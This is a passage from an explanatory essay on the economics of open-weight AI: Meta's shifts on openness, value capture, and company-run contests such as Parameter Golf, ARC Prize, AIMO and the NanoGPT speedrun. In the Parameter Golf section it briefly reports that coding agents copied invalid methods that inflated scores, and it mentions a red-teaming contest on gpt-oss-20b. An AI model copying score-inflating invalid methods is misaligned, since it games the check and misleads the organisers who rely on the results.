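Lambert suggests that Chinese companies also save money by learning from one another. He cites two estimates, both with wide margins of error, that about 80% of the compute behind a leading model goes to research and experiments rather than the final training run. If one company publishes a detailed account of what worked, its competitors can skip some of those experiments. Each company gets something back for publishing as long as the others keep publishing too.

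### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its position more visibly than any other large developer. It launched Llama in February 2023 and, over several versions, became the main Western supplier of open-weight models. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". But a year later he wrote, in a letter reported by Fortune (2025), that superintelligence would bring new risks, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

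Meta also had a commercial reason to hold back model weights. Llama had "underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). Meta hired a new team, formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and prioritized models it could keep closed and charge for. These became the Muse family, and Llama seemed likely to be retired.

Meta turned back towards open weights on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) called its licence "permissive". Meta trained the model by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, here the closed Muse Spark. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark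 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks". An independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to check whether each release met them.

Nine weeks later, Meta kept its promise to release the weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta gave the model extra safety training because the company can't take back weights that people have downloaded. The announcement mentions tests under Meta's own safety framework but doesn't mention the independent board. The licence lets "many developers" use the model for free, with some commercial limits. Amazon's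 Ergo has since replaced it as the leading American open-weight model.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg argues that a few institutions shouldn't control superintelligence. He may well believe this, but the argument applied just as much while Meta kept Muse closed. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) points to other likely motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the company wanted to regain momentum and reassure investors. Openness also set Meta apart from its American rivals and gave it a case for government support against Chinese competitors.

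This history fits Habibi's theory only in part. Under the theory, companies close their models when they are ahead, but Meta turned to closed models while it was behind, apparently hoping to build something it could charge for. It returned to open weights when the new models hadn't caught up. Expected income may therefore matter as much as whether a company is ahead. For volunteers, this means that a company may stay committed to open weights only as long as it has a business reason to.

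### Who captures the value

Critics of open weights worry that releasing them shifts income from the companies that train models to the companies that run them. Suppose a closed model costs $10 for a certain amount of text, of which $4 pays for computing power and $6 goes to the developer. If the weights are free, cloud companies can compete to run the model, and the price falls towards $4. The developer loses the $6 that could have paid for research, while cloud companies and chip makers still get paid. Seven other companies offered access to Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released it.

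In this example, most of the $6 goes to users through lower prices. Compute providers gain mainly if those lower prices lead people to use AI more, or if chips are scarce enough to keep compute prices high. The risk to research is more direct, because a developer that can't recover its costs has less reason to train another model. Nvidia can recover them by selling a complement, its chips, but a startup with nothing else to sell needs another source of funding.

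Defenders of open weights reply that a shared foundation redirects investment. Companies that adopted Linux no longer had to write their own operating system and could spend the money on what ran on top of it. Many also paid engineers to improve Linux, since their businesses relied on it. Habibi mentions an older example, the nineteenth-century iron makers of England's Cleveland district, who freely shared improvements to their blast furnaces while still competing with one another.

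The comparison with Linux is imperfect because Linux's users share the cost of maintaining it, whereas with open models, Lambert writes, "almost all the cost falls on the model developer". He argues that companies may eventually need a consortium to pay for leading open models. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that develop open models together, is a step towards one.

PyTorch is an example of what can happen when a company shares control of technology that others build on. Osborne describes a study by Yue and Nagle of contributions to the project after Meta handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. Meta contributed much less, chip makers contributed more, and app developers and cloud companies contributed about as much as before. Overall activity didn't increase. Chip makers sell a complement to PyTorch, so the fact that they took over part of the work supports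 the view that investment moves to those who benefit. But PyTorch is software, and the cost of a large training run is harder to share this way.

Forcing companies to be more open could have unwanted effects. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an established developer whose customer could later switch to a newcomer's model. Openness makes the established model cheaper to adapt, but it can also make the newcomer's model easier to use. The more the customer learns from working with the established model, the more reason it has to stay. When the customer learns little, the developer does best with full openness and a high fee. When the customer learns more, the developer restricts openness to stop it from leaving. When the customer learns more still, its experience is enough to keep it, and the developer can open up again.

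Before any openness law, the developer may charge a low fee at first to help the customer gain experience. If a law requires full openness, switching to a newcomer's model can become so attractive that the low fee is no longer profitable, and the developer raises it. The customer may then do less with the developer's model at first, even though it is more open. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society is greater than the later gain from easier use of the newcomer's model. The trap can disappear if customers can take their experience with them when they switch.

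## How company-run contests reward and recruit volunteers

A company can recruit volunteers by setting a public problem and offering a reward, rather than waiting for them to pick up its models. In spring 2026, OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model on a very small budget. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 1,000 participants and over 2,000 entries.

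### The task and the score

Entrants had ten minutes to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. The model's weights and training code together had to fit in 16 million bytes (16 MB), about as much as a few photographs. A model that small is no use as a chatbot. *Parameter Golf*, an entrant's history of the contest, gives a near-record model's answer to 15 times 13, which ends by repeating the number 1000 over and over. The contest was about training methods. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Sherry in *Want a Job at OpenAI?* that the contest recreated problems his researchers face in pre-training.

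The test text came from FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned web pages. The model goes through the text in order and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The score, in bits per byte (BPB), depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

BPB = −Σₖ log₂ p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) / number of bytes in the text

Here p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) is the probability the model gave the correct token given the earlier ones, and Σₖ sums over every token in the text. A token given a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one given 1/16 adds 4 bits. If those two tokens make up eight bytes of text, the score is 5/8, or 0.625. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave each of the 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8.

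OpenAI supplied a working baseline model that scored 1.2244. The final record was 1.0565, about 14% lower, which means the typical probability per byte of correct text (the geometric mean) rose from 43% to 48%. Extra training time alone would have achieved much less. The contest documentation on Mintlify includes a run in which the baseline design trained for four hours, 24 times the limit, and improved only to 1.2074.

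### From copied repository to leaderboard

Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf* (2026) explains how to enter. Runpod rents out chips and was the contest's official supplier. An entry went through five steps:

1. The entrant copied OpenAI's repository on GitHub, which contained the baseline, the data scripts and the scoring code.
2. She changed the training script and tried out her ideas on a single rented H100.
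3. She ran the finished version on eight H100s, usually three times, because results vary from run to run. Each run could take ten minutes for training and another ten for the test.
4. She opened a pull request, a public proposal to add her files to OpenAI's repository, with her code, training logs, scores and an explanation of the method.
5. The organisers reviewed the entry and, if it was a valid record, added it to the leaderboard.

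Eight H100s cost about $20 an hour, so three full runs cost roughly $20. The failed experiments before them could cost far more.

A new record was supposed to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with p < 0.01, meaning that luck would produce such a good result less than 1% of the time if the new model were no better. The organisers later relaxed this rule. In late April, the organiser cocohearts applied a cutoff of p < 0.25 (*Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix*, 2026). On the leaderboard in OpenAI's repository, the entrant codemath3000 lowered the record from 1.0614 to 1.0611 with p = 0.188. A separate track accepted unusual ideas that didn't set records.

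Anyone could read an entry as soon as it was posted. *Chasing 1.18 BPB* (2026), written by an entrant, describes the explanations as "weirdly generous for a live competition". But entrants had a selfish reason to publish early, because the organisers ranked records by when each pull request was opened.

### Three techniques behind the record

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. Before any further compression, 16 million bytes hold 8 million weights at 16 bits each, or about 21 million at 6 bits. But rounding the weights makes predictions worse. Leading entrants used GPTQ, an existing method that rounds some of a layer's weights and then adjusts the others to compensate for the error.

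The entrants also saved space by using the same weights more than once. A language model normally passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The final design had 11 layers but ran three of the middle ones three times, for 17 steps in all. The extra steps took up no space but slowed training, so the entrants switched on the repetition only after about three and a half minutes.

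In test-time training, the model keeps learning during the test. It predicts one chunk of a document, the program records the score, and the model then trains on that chunk. If an unusual name appears in the first chunk, the model can predict it better in the next. Scoring must come first, because otherwise the model would be tested on text it had already trained on. OpenAI allowed the technique but said such entries needed careful review.

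The record fell to 1.1228 in the first five days, which accounted for about 60% of the total improvement. The rest came from mostly small gains over more than five weeks.

### What entrants, OpenAI and Runpod got

Runpod (2026) offered up to $1 million in credits to rent its chips, "subject to availability". Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, published after the contest, reports that participants used $249,550, about a quarter of the maximum.

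| Compute credits | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advertised | Up to $1,000,000 |
| Used | $249,550 |
| Codes created | 5,100 |
| Codes redeemed | 2,700 |
| Average use per redeemed code | $92 |

The codes were worth $25, $500 or $1,000. The average was $92, enough for less than five hours on eight H100s, so most people can't have used a large grant. Runpod doesn't break the total down by size, so it's unclear whether people requested small amounts or were only given small amounts. OpenAI's review still lists a $1,000,000 sponsorship. The credits helped people without access to such chips, but participants received far less than $1 million.

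The credits also made sense for Runpod, which rents out the GPUs that contestants needed. A record attempt required eight H100s, and OpenAI's instructions recommended Runpod's ready-made set-up.

Sherry described the reward as a full-time job, but OpenAI's official terms did not promise one. They described the leaderboard as "for entertainment purposes only" and left any opportunities to OpenAI's discretion, whatever an entrant's rank. OpenAI did advertise a job for early-career researchers, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, which offered $295,000 a year plus equity and started on 3 June 2026. The advertisement listed a top or novel performance in an OpenAI challenge among its preferred qualifications, alongside Olympiad results and research. Successful applicants needed permission to work in the United States by the start date, which ruled out some people who could enter the contest.

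OpenAI says that the contest became "a meaningful talent discovery surface", but its review doesn't say how many people it interviewed or hired, so the main reward is hard to value. Even a small chance of an interview may have mattered to people with few other ways to get one. *OpenAI Parameter Golf*, written by a self-taught entrant with no computer science degree, values open contests because they judge people by what they can do rather than by their résumés. Signalling theory would predict something close to this, since people without credentials have the most to gain from work that employers can see.

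The contest was open to adults living where OpenAI offers its API, except in Argentina, Brazil and places under trade sanctions. Entrants had to publish their code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, even in a commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice. They also let OpenAI use their names and projects in its publicity.

OpenAI therefore had no exclusive claim on the ideas, since a rival could read the same pull requests and use the same code. Recruiting gave OpenAI more of an advantage, because entrants could introduce themselves through its form and the terms allowed it to consider their data for job opportunities. How much the techniques helped OpenAI's own models is unknown. Some address problems that large models share, such as the space needed to store weights, while others may help only under a 16 MB limit.

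### What a simple model of contests predicts

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the standard model of such contests in 1980. Each entrant's chance of winning equals her share of everyone's total effort. If she puts in effort worth x, the others put in X altogether, and the prize is worth V, her expected gain is:

V × x / (x + X) − x

One more dollar of effort raises her expected winnings by V × X / (x + X)². She keeps adding effort until that gain falls to one dollar. When all n entrants are equal, the others together put in X = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives:

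x = V(n − 1) / n²

For a prize of $1 million, the formula gives these results:

| Equal entrants | Effort by each | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| 1,000 | $999 | $999,000 |

With 1,000 entrants competing for $1 million, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, which is worth $1,000 on average, and spends $999 on it. Together the entrants spend $999,000, nearly the whole value of the prize.

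The last row uses Parameter Golf's approximate number of participants and its advertised credits. Participants received the credits to do the work, regardless of how they placed, so the credits weren't a prize. The closest thing to a prize was a job, which several people could win and whose value depended on their other offers.

In the model, effort is also purely a cost. Suppose every dollar's worth of effort brings back 50 cents' worth of learning and enjoyment. The net cost of effort is then halved, and the same calculation gives $1,998 of effort per entrant. Total effort comes to almost $2 million, twice the prize, even though every entrant is acting rationally. This may be why a contest can attract so much work for an uncertain reward. It also helps explain why people enter the non-record track, which they would have little reason to do under the simple model.

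Shared code is another problem for the model, in which one entrant's effort only hurts the others' chances. In Parameter Golf, each published improvement gave everyone a better starting point. OpenAI wanted the techniques as well as the ranking, so it gained even from entrants who had no hope of winning.

In August 2025 OpenAI ran a contest on Kaggle, a data-science contest site, to find new safety flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It offered $500,000 in cash prizes, and the judges came from OpenAI and other laboratories. OpenAI said it would afterwards publish a report and an open dataset for testing models, both based on the flaws the judges confirmed.

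### How coding agents changed the contest

The vast majority of Parameter Golf's entrants mentioned using coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. OpenAI says agents made it quicker to set up experiments and understand unfamiliar code, and easier to try ideas that people might otherwise have skipped. But in *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes changes to his code that seven AI models had all recommended and that all made his score worse.

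Easy entry also led to many small variations on the leading entries. On some days OpenAI received hundreds, too many for its staff to read, so it used Codex, its own coding agent, to build a bot that flagged entries for human review. When an invalid method produced an unusually good score, other people's agents sometimes copied it. OpenAI's *Pull requests*, the public list of entries, included one on 27 March that claimed a score of 0.00000035, which would mean storing a million bytes of text in less than one bit.

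Copying could also spread an honest mistake. In the last days of the contest, several entrants reported implausibly low scores. They had prepared their data with a widely copied script whose default setting started the training data at document 10,000. The test covered documents 0 to 49,999, so their models had trained on 80% of the test. Most of them did not know about the error.

The entrant with the most records was Aiden, an agent built by the company Weco. It produced seven of the 47 accepted record entries, according to AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026). The most by any human was three (AI Engineer, 2026, slides from the same talk). Agents made it cheaper to take part, but competing at the top could still be expensive. Aiden ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days on one H100 machine. If the machine had the usual eight chips, renting it at Runpod's price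 would have cost about $10,600, more than ten times the largest credit.

OpenAI's terms barred entries "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means", which, read literally, would have excluded entries from Weco's agent, Aiden. The wording looks like a standard anti-spam clause, and the organisers evidently didn't apply it to agents. Weco had a commercial reason to compete. It now offers companies early access to Aiden on a page that advertises the agent's results, so the contest helped show what a product could do, as well as what people could do.

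#### Who deserved the record?

Most leading entries combined several people's work. The 1.0614 record, for example, added a fix by aquariouseworkman to a design that Aiden had submitted as "dexhunter". It also built on another entrant's code and relied on a third entry for the repeat runs. A leaderboard shows only who posted which score and when. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* traced where the code came from and found that entries often weren't based on the record just before them.

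The winning entry was an extreme case of this problem. Shortly before the deadline, codemath3000 opened six pull requests with code but no final results, ran them afterwards and closed five. The remaining one became the record. By codemath3000's account, it used an exact copy of the training script from another late entry. The main differences were correctly prepared data and one changed quantization setting. The organisers rejected the original entry because its data was prepared incorrectly, so its author got no leaderboard place for it.

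Another entrant, andrewbaggio1, objected in the discussion under *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026) that allowing this would let people open any number of untested entries at the deadline and keep whichever did best. codemath3000 replied that the six were a small, planned set of combinations, and that there had been no time to test them because the entry they built on had appeared only 37 minutes before the deadline. The organisers accepted the result because the code had been public in time. They applied a deadline of 1 May, although the official terms had set it for 30 April.

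The objection has some force because the winning margin was only about 0.0011 BPB. In the comments on cocohearts's *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard* (2026), codemath3000 gave the standard deviation between runs of an earlier entry as 0.0009. If someone submits six equally good entries with that much variation and averages three runs of each, the best score will, on average, be about 0.0007 better than that entry's true average. This wouldn't explain the whole margin, and the six actual entries weren't equally good, but the effect is too large to ignore.

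#### A weaker signal of skill

A high rank could reflect an agent's work, other people's code, good timing or luck, as well as the entrant's own ability. Hardware also mattered. Maio rented supposedly identical machines in different countries, and one in India trained 2.4 times as fast as one in Japan. An employer can learn more from an entrant's explanations and an interview than from her rank. Some employers may also want people who are good at directing agents, and would see an entrant's use of agents as part of that skill.

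Contest organisers have responded to AI agents in opposite ways. In *I'm running a programming contest*, Royalty (2026) describes designing the July 2026 ICFP contest, a long-running three-day programming competition, so that nobody could win just by leaving an agent running. He and his friends invented a language whose programs are two-dimensional drawings, in which little figures carry out instructions by walking over them. By contrast, participants in OpenAI's *Humanity's Last Hackathon*, which opened in May, were asked to use Codex to speed up the code that runs AI models on Mac computers, and all of them could use it for free.

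## Contests that require winners to publish their work

Some contest sponsors pay winners only if they publish how they won. ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets puzzles for AI systems, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize both have this rule. The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer-run race to train a small language model, offers no money, but its record-holders share their methods too.

### What entrants give up

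A published method is a public good, meaning that everyone can use it and nobody's use leaves less for others. Companies often have little reason to pay for public goods, because most of the benefit goes to people who pay them nothing. A sponsor can pay instead, but the entrant loses whatever she could have earned by keeping her method secret. She gains from publishing if:

pV + R > S

Here p is her chance of winning, V is the prize, R is the value of the recognition and S is the value of secrecy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 50% chance of winning $75,000 and that the recognition is worth $10,000. Publishing is worth $47,500 to her. A student who could earn only $5,000 by keeping the method secret should publish it. A start-up that expects to earn $500,000 from the same method should not enter unless the prize is above $980,000.

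A publication rule tends to attract methods that their inventors can't easily sell. These methods may still be very useful to others, and a sponsor gets good value by paying for them.

The timing of publication also matters. Since 2025, ARC Prize has required teams to publish before they receive their official scores on the hidden test. If teams saw their scores first, those that narrowly lost could keep their methods secret, and a winner could advertise its score while turning down the money. In 2024, the team MindsAI had the top score on an earlier version of the test, 55.5%, but won no prize because it didn't publish its method. It published in 2025, when it came third.

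### ARC Prize

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the original ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a system can work out something new. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of simple video games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out what counts as winning and plan its moves. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI.

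Entries run on Kaggle without internet access, so they can't call closed models such as GPT or Claude. They also have to run on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) lists the 2026 limits as four Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours on ARC-AGI-2 and one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours on ARC-AGI-3.

To be eligible for a prize, ARC Prize entrants must release their own code and methods under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse them without giving credit. Anything they take from others only needs a licence that allows public sharing. A winner can therefore build on a company's open-weight model even if the company has never published its training data.

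ARC Prize's 2026 contest offered $2 million in all. According to *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the puzzle track offered $275,000 for the eight best scores, $275,000 for the best written account of a solution and a $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%. The games track offered $850,000, but $700,000 of that was for a perfect score, according to *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best ARC-AGI-2 contest score | 24.03% (NVARC) | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen) |
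| Best ARC-AGI-3 contest score | No main contest | 72.56% (Tufa Labs) |
| Teams | 1,455 | 8,466 across both contests |
| Papers | 90 | 708 |

The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025) and the 2026 figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and shared the bonus, although the advertised rules promised it to the first team to pass that score. Nobody won the $700,000.

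The games track also had two rounds of prizes, in June and September, for teams that published early. Without these prizes, a leading team would have good reason to hide its method until the deadline. Tufa Labs won the June round, published its code and still won the final contest.

### What the prize buys when closed models score higher

In 2025 the best closed systems scored well above the contest winner, NVARC, but cost more to run. ARC Prize measured NVARC's score at 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20, and a system that the start-up Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at about $30. Poetiq also published its software, though it won no contest prize.

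The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to compare because closed models' scores depend heavily on the software around them. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while adapted set-ups also preserve its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher when it could retain its reasoning and condense a long history.

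| System | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs' 72.56% is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score but far below the closed models' adapted scores, which are the fairer comparison because contest teams build their software specifically for these games. The contest also uses its own hidden games, which may be easier or harder than those on the leaderboard.

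The contest entries are much cheaper to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62.7% in September at a cost of $26,000. A full nine-hour run of a contest entry would cost $18, assuming the chip it uses rents for $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of developing the entry and training its underlying model.

Publication also lets other people build on the work, whereas a closed model's perfect score shows only that the games are solvable. NVARC improved on a method that the ARChitects, another team, used to win in 2024. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) then combined NVARC with its own program, which uses no neural network. That program alone had scored 13.33% on a public set of puzzles, and the combination reached 31.53% on the Kaggle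 leaderboard. Case and Danger released their code under CC0 as well.

In 2026 the winners of the paper track published a method that lets a model keep a complete record of what it has seen and done in a game and search that record with code. The adapted set-ups used with closed models address much the same memory problem.

But the prize doesn't pay for the base model. Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, uses an Alibaba Qwen model with 176 billion weights. To make it fit, Frieder removed some of its parts and stored others at three bits per weight. The agents run on software from OpenAI's Codex. All three June winners on ARC-AGI-3 also used company models, either Qwen or Google's Gemma. According to ARC Prize (2026), Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, rather than hand-built tools.

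Companies' progress may therefore account for much of the rise from 24% to 91%. It can't account for all of the contest's progress, because one entrant trained a model of only 76 million weights from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, above the winning score of 2025. The prize still produces cheap, public methods for getting more out of models, and some ideas that don't need a company's model.

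### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

XTX Markets, a London trading firm, created the AIMO Prize in 2023 with a $10 million fund. Half is for a publicly shared AI model that performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The rest pays for smaller contests along the way. Entrants run their models offline on Kaggle.

| Round | Score out of 50 | First prize | Company models involved |
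|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2024 | 29 (Numina, a non-profit, with Hugging Face staff) | $131,072 | DeepSeekMath |
| 2, 2025 | 34 (Nvidia) | $262,144 | Qwen2.5, trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ |
| 3, from November 2025 | 38 (leader on 1 December 2025) | About $270,000 | Entrants could use models about the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b |

The third-round details come from a forum post, *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), which gives an early score rather than a final result. Each round had new problems, so a rise from 29 to 34 doesn't measure exactly how much the models improved.

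Both winners relied heavily on companies' open-weight models. Numina fine-tuned a model that DeepSeek had already trained on mathematics. Nvidia's team fine-tuned one of Alibaba's models on worked solutions written by DeepSeek and Alibaba models. *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)* describes a third-round solver built around OpenAI's model, with added steps to check the model's reasoning and extract the final answer.

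A company can gain from a contest even when it has to share what it learns. Nvidia had little to lose by publishing its team's methods, because better free models help it sell chips. It didn't need the prize either, and Nvidia's *Math Test?* reports that the team directed the money to the company's charitable foundation. The company also got a better product by using data and techniques from the contest to train its own model, Llama Nemotron Ultra.

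In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with a stricter openness requirement. Entrants may start only from Olmo, SmolLM or Apertus, three model families with public training data as well as weights. This rules out the Qwen and DeepSeek models that earlier winners used, and lets researchers look for the test problems in the base model's training data. Experts grade full proofs on six IMO-style problems, whereas earlier rounds checked only final answers.

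Outside the contest, companies' open-weight models have become much better at olympiad problems. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* describes a test of eight models on the 2026 IMO problems, with graders who didn't know which model had written each proof. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Cline ran the test only once, in the coding agent it sells, but the result suggests that a prize for better scores alone now adds less than a prize for models whose training outsiders can examine.

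### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, started the speedrun in 2024 from code by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100 chips, as in the later Parameter Golf, but they try to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb as quickly as possible. Loss, like bits per byte, falls as predictions improve, and 3.28 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3.8% (e^−3.28).

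*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets only a few other rules. Entrants may not change the text or its order, and they must do enough runs to show with p < 0.01 that their average loss meets the target. They also can't use certain settings that save seconds of training but can add half an hour of preparation. The code is under the MIT licence, and Jordan describes the reward as "clout".

| Date | Record | Change |
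|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better settings and position information |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A faster way to handle long passages |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches of text |
| October 2025 | 2.33 minutes | Many smaller changes |

The last time listed comes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). *NanoGPT Speedrun*, an AI-generated summary of the project, puts the record below 90 seconds in 2026, but it is weaker evidence than the project's own logs.

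Most of the early gain came from needing 93% less text. Karpathy's baseline processed 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, while the three-minute version processed 0.73 billion. Processing speed rose only 10%, from about 222 million to 243 million tokens a minute.

Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's tricks probably won't work on larger models. But when he used the October 2024 version to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, the model matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test. Training cost $233, compared with $576 using Karpathy's method. In January 2026, Karpathy used many of the speedrun's improvements to train a model that beat the original GPT-2. This cost about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent training GPT-2 in 2019.

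### How Muon works

Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that decides how to change the weights after each batch of text. The usual choice is Adam, or its variant AdamW, which treats each weight separately. Muon treats the weights in a layer as a grid, or matrix, and changes them together:

1. The program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors.
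2. Muon adds this gradient to a fading total of earlier ones, called momentum. It typically keeps 95% of the old total at each step.
3. It evens out the momentum, so that no single pattern of change dominates.
4. It moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction.

The third step is new. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength. In training, a few strong patterns often drown out the rest, including rare but useful ones, so Muon gives all the patterns roughly equal strength.

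Finding every pattern exactly would take too long, so Muon uses a shortcut known as a Newton–Schulz iteration. It first scales the matrix so that no strength is above 1. Then it does a series of matrix multiplications that change every strength s at once, without having to find the patterns:

new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Muon repeats this five times. A pattern's strength goes from 0.01 to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70. A pattern that starts 90 times as strong, at 0.9, ends at almost the same strength, 0.68.

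In the speedrun, the extra work added less than 2% to the training time, and the model needed about a third less text than with Adam. Muon also uses less memory, because it keeps one running total for each weight instead of Adam's two. The computation in the third step grows quickly with model size, though, and *Gram Newton-Schulz* presents a faster way to do that step. Muon updates only the model's hidden layers, while Adam usually updates the input and output layers.

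Jordan had tested many of Muon's details in an earlier race to train image classifiers, and Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested the Newton–Schulz shortcut in a draft paper that Bernstein sent him. Anyone could easily check whether Muon worked by rerunning the speedrun code against a strong competitor.

### From the speedrun to commercial models

Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, and NVIDIA names GLM-5 as another leading model trained with it. Neither model's developer needed Jordan's permission or had to pay him. Both developers published their models' weights, so some of the benefit returned to the public, but a closed laboratory could use Muon just as freely and return nothing.

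Companies have also improved the tools. Nvidia added support for Muon to Megatron, its software for training large models. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* uses the speedrun's records to test whether AI agents can reproduce 19 of the improvements.

Many of the improvements behind the 2025 records had appeared only in the speedrun's public repository, where researchers would have to know to look for them. A contest can make people release their code, but someone still has to explain it and test it elsewhere.

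### Whether contests keep people in open work

Jordan now works at OpenAI, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). The move fits signalling theory, since Muon was a highly visible demonstration of skill. OpenAI can keep Jordan's later ideas secret, though it can't withdraw the published method. When a company hires someone who became known through an open contest, the public may therefore lose access to their later work.

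The speedrun continued without Jordan's entries. He contributed to every record from the second to the tenth, which was set in November 2024. Other people set the next eleven, through January 2025, and the record kept falling after that. Because the code was public, newcomers could start from the latest version.

Some winners already worked for companies. Ivan Sorokin was on Nvidia's winning AIMO team and also co-wrote the paper on NVARC, the 2025 ARC Prize winner. Contests like these can bring company researchers into open work for a while and lead volunteers to company jobs, but these individual cases can't show how often people move in either direction.

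Prize money alone could support very few people in open work. Faisal reports that ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million in 2026, including about $450,000 to Chen. Chen's share could pay for several years of independent research. An equal split of the full amount among the 8,466 teams would have given each less than $120.

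## What volunteers build after a company releases a model

Numina, Nvidia's AIMO team and the June winners on ARC-AGI-3 all started from weights that a company had trained, as most volunteers outside contests now do. A new model is useful to other people only if it offers something the best free one doesn't, so once a company has released a strong general model, a volunteer project that trains a weaker one adds little. But almost any work that makes the strong model cheaper, better tested or more specialised will find users.

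### The cost of starting from scratch

Teuken-7B, the European model, took 800,000 chip-hours to pre-train. That much time would cost $2 million at the $2.50 an hour that Runpod charged for an H100 during Parameter Golf, though the project used other machines and paid in other ways.

Now take a volunteer who fine-tunes a finished model of about the same size on 100 million tokens, or roughly 75 million words. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

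6 × 7 billion weights × 100 million tokens = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second takes 10,500 seconds, or just under three hours. She may have to rent several chips at once to get enough memory, but the total chip time stays about the same. The scores in the last two rows below are invented.

| | Training from scratch | Adapting a released model |
|---|---|---|
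| Chip time | 800,000 hours | About 3 hours |
| Cost at $2.50 an hour | $2 million | About $7 |
| Score on the volunteer's task | 40 | 65 |
| Gain over a free model that scores 60 | None | 5 points |

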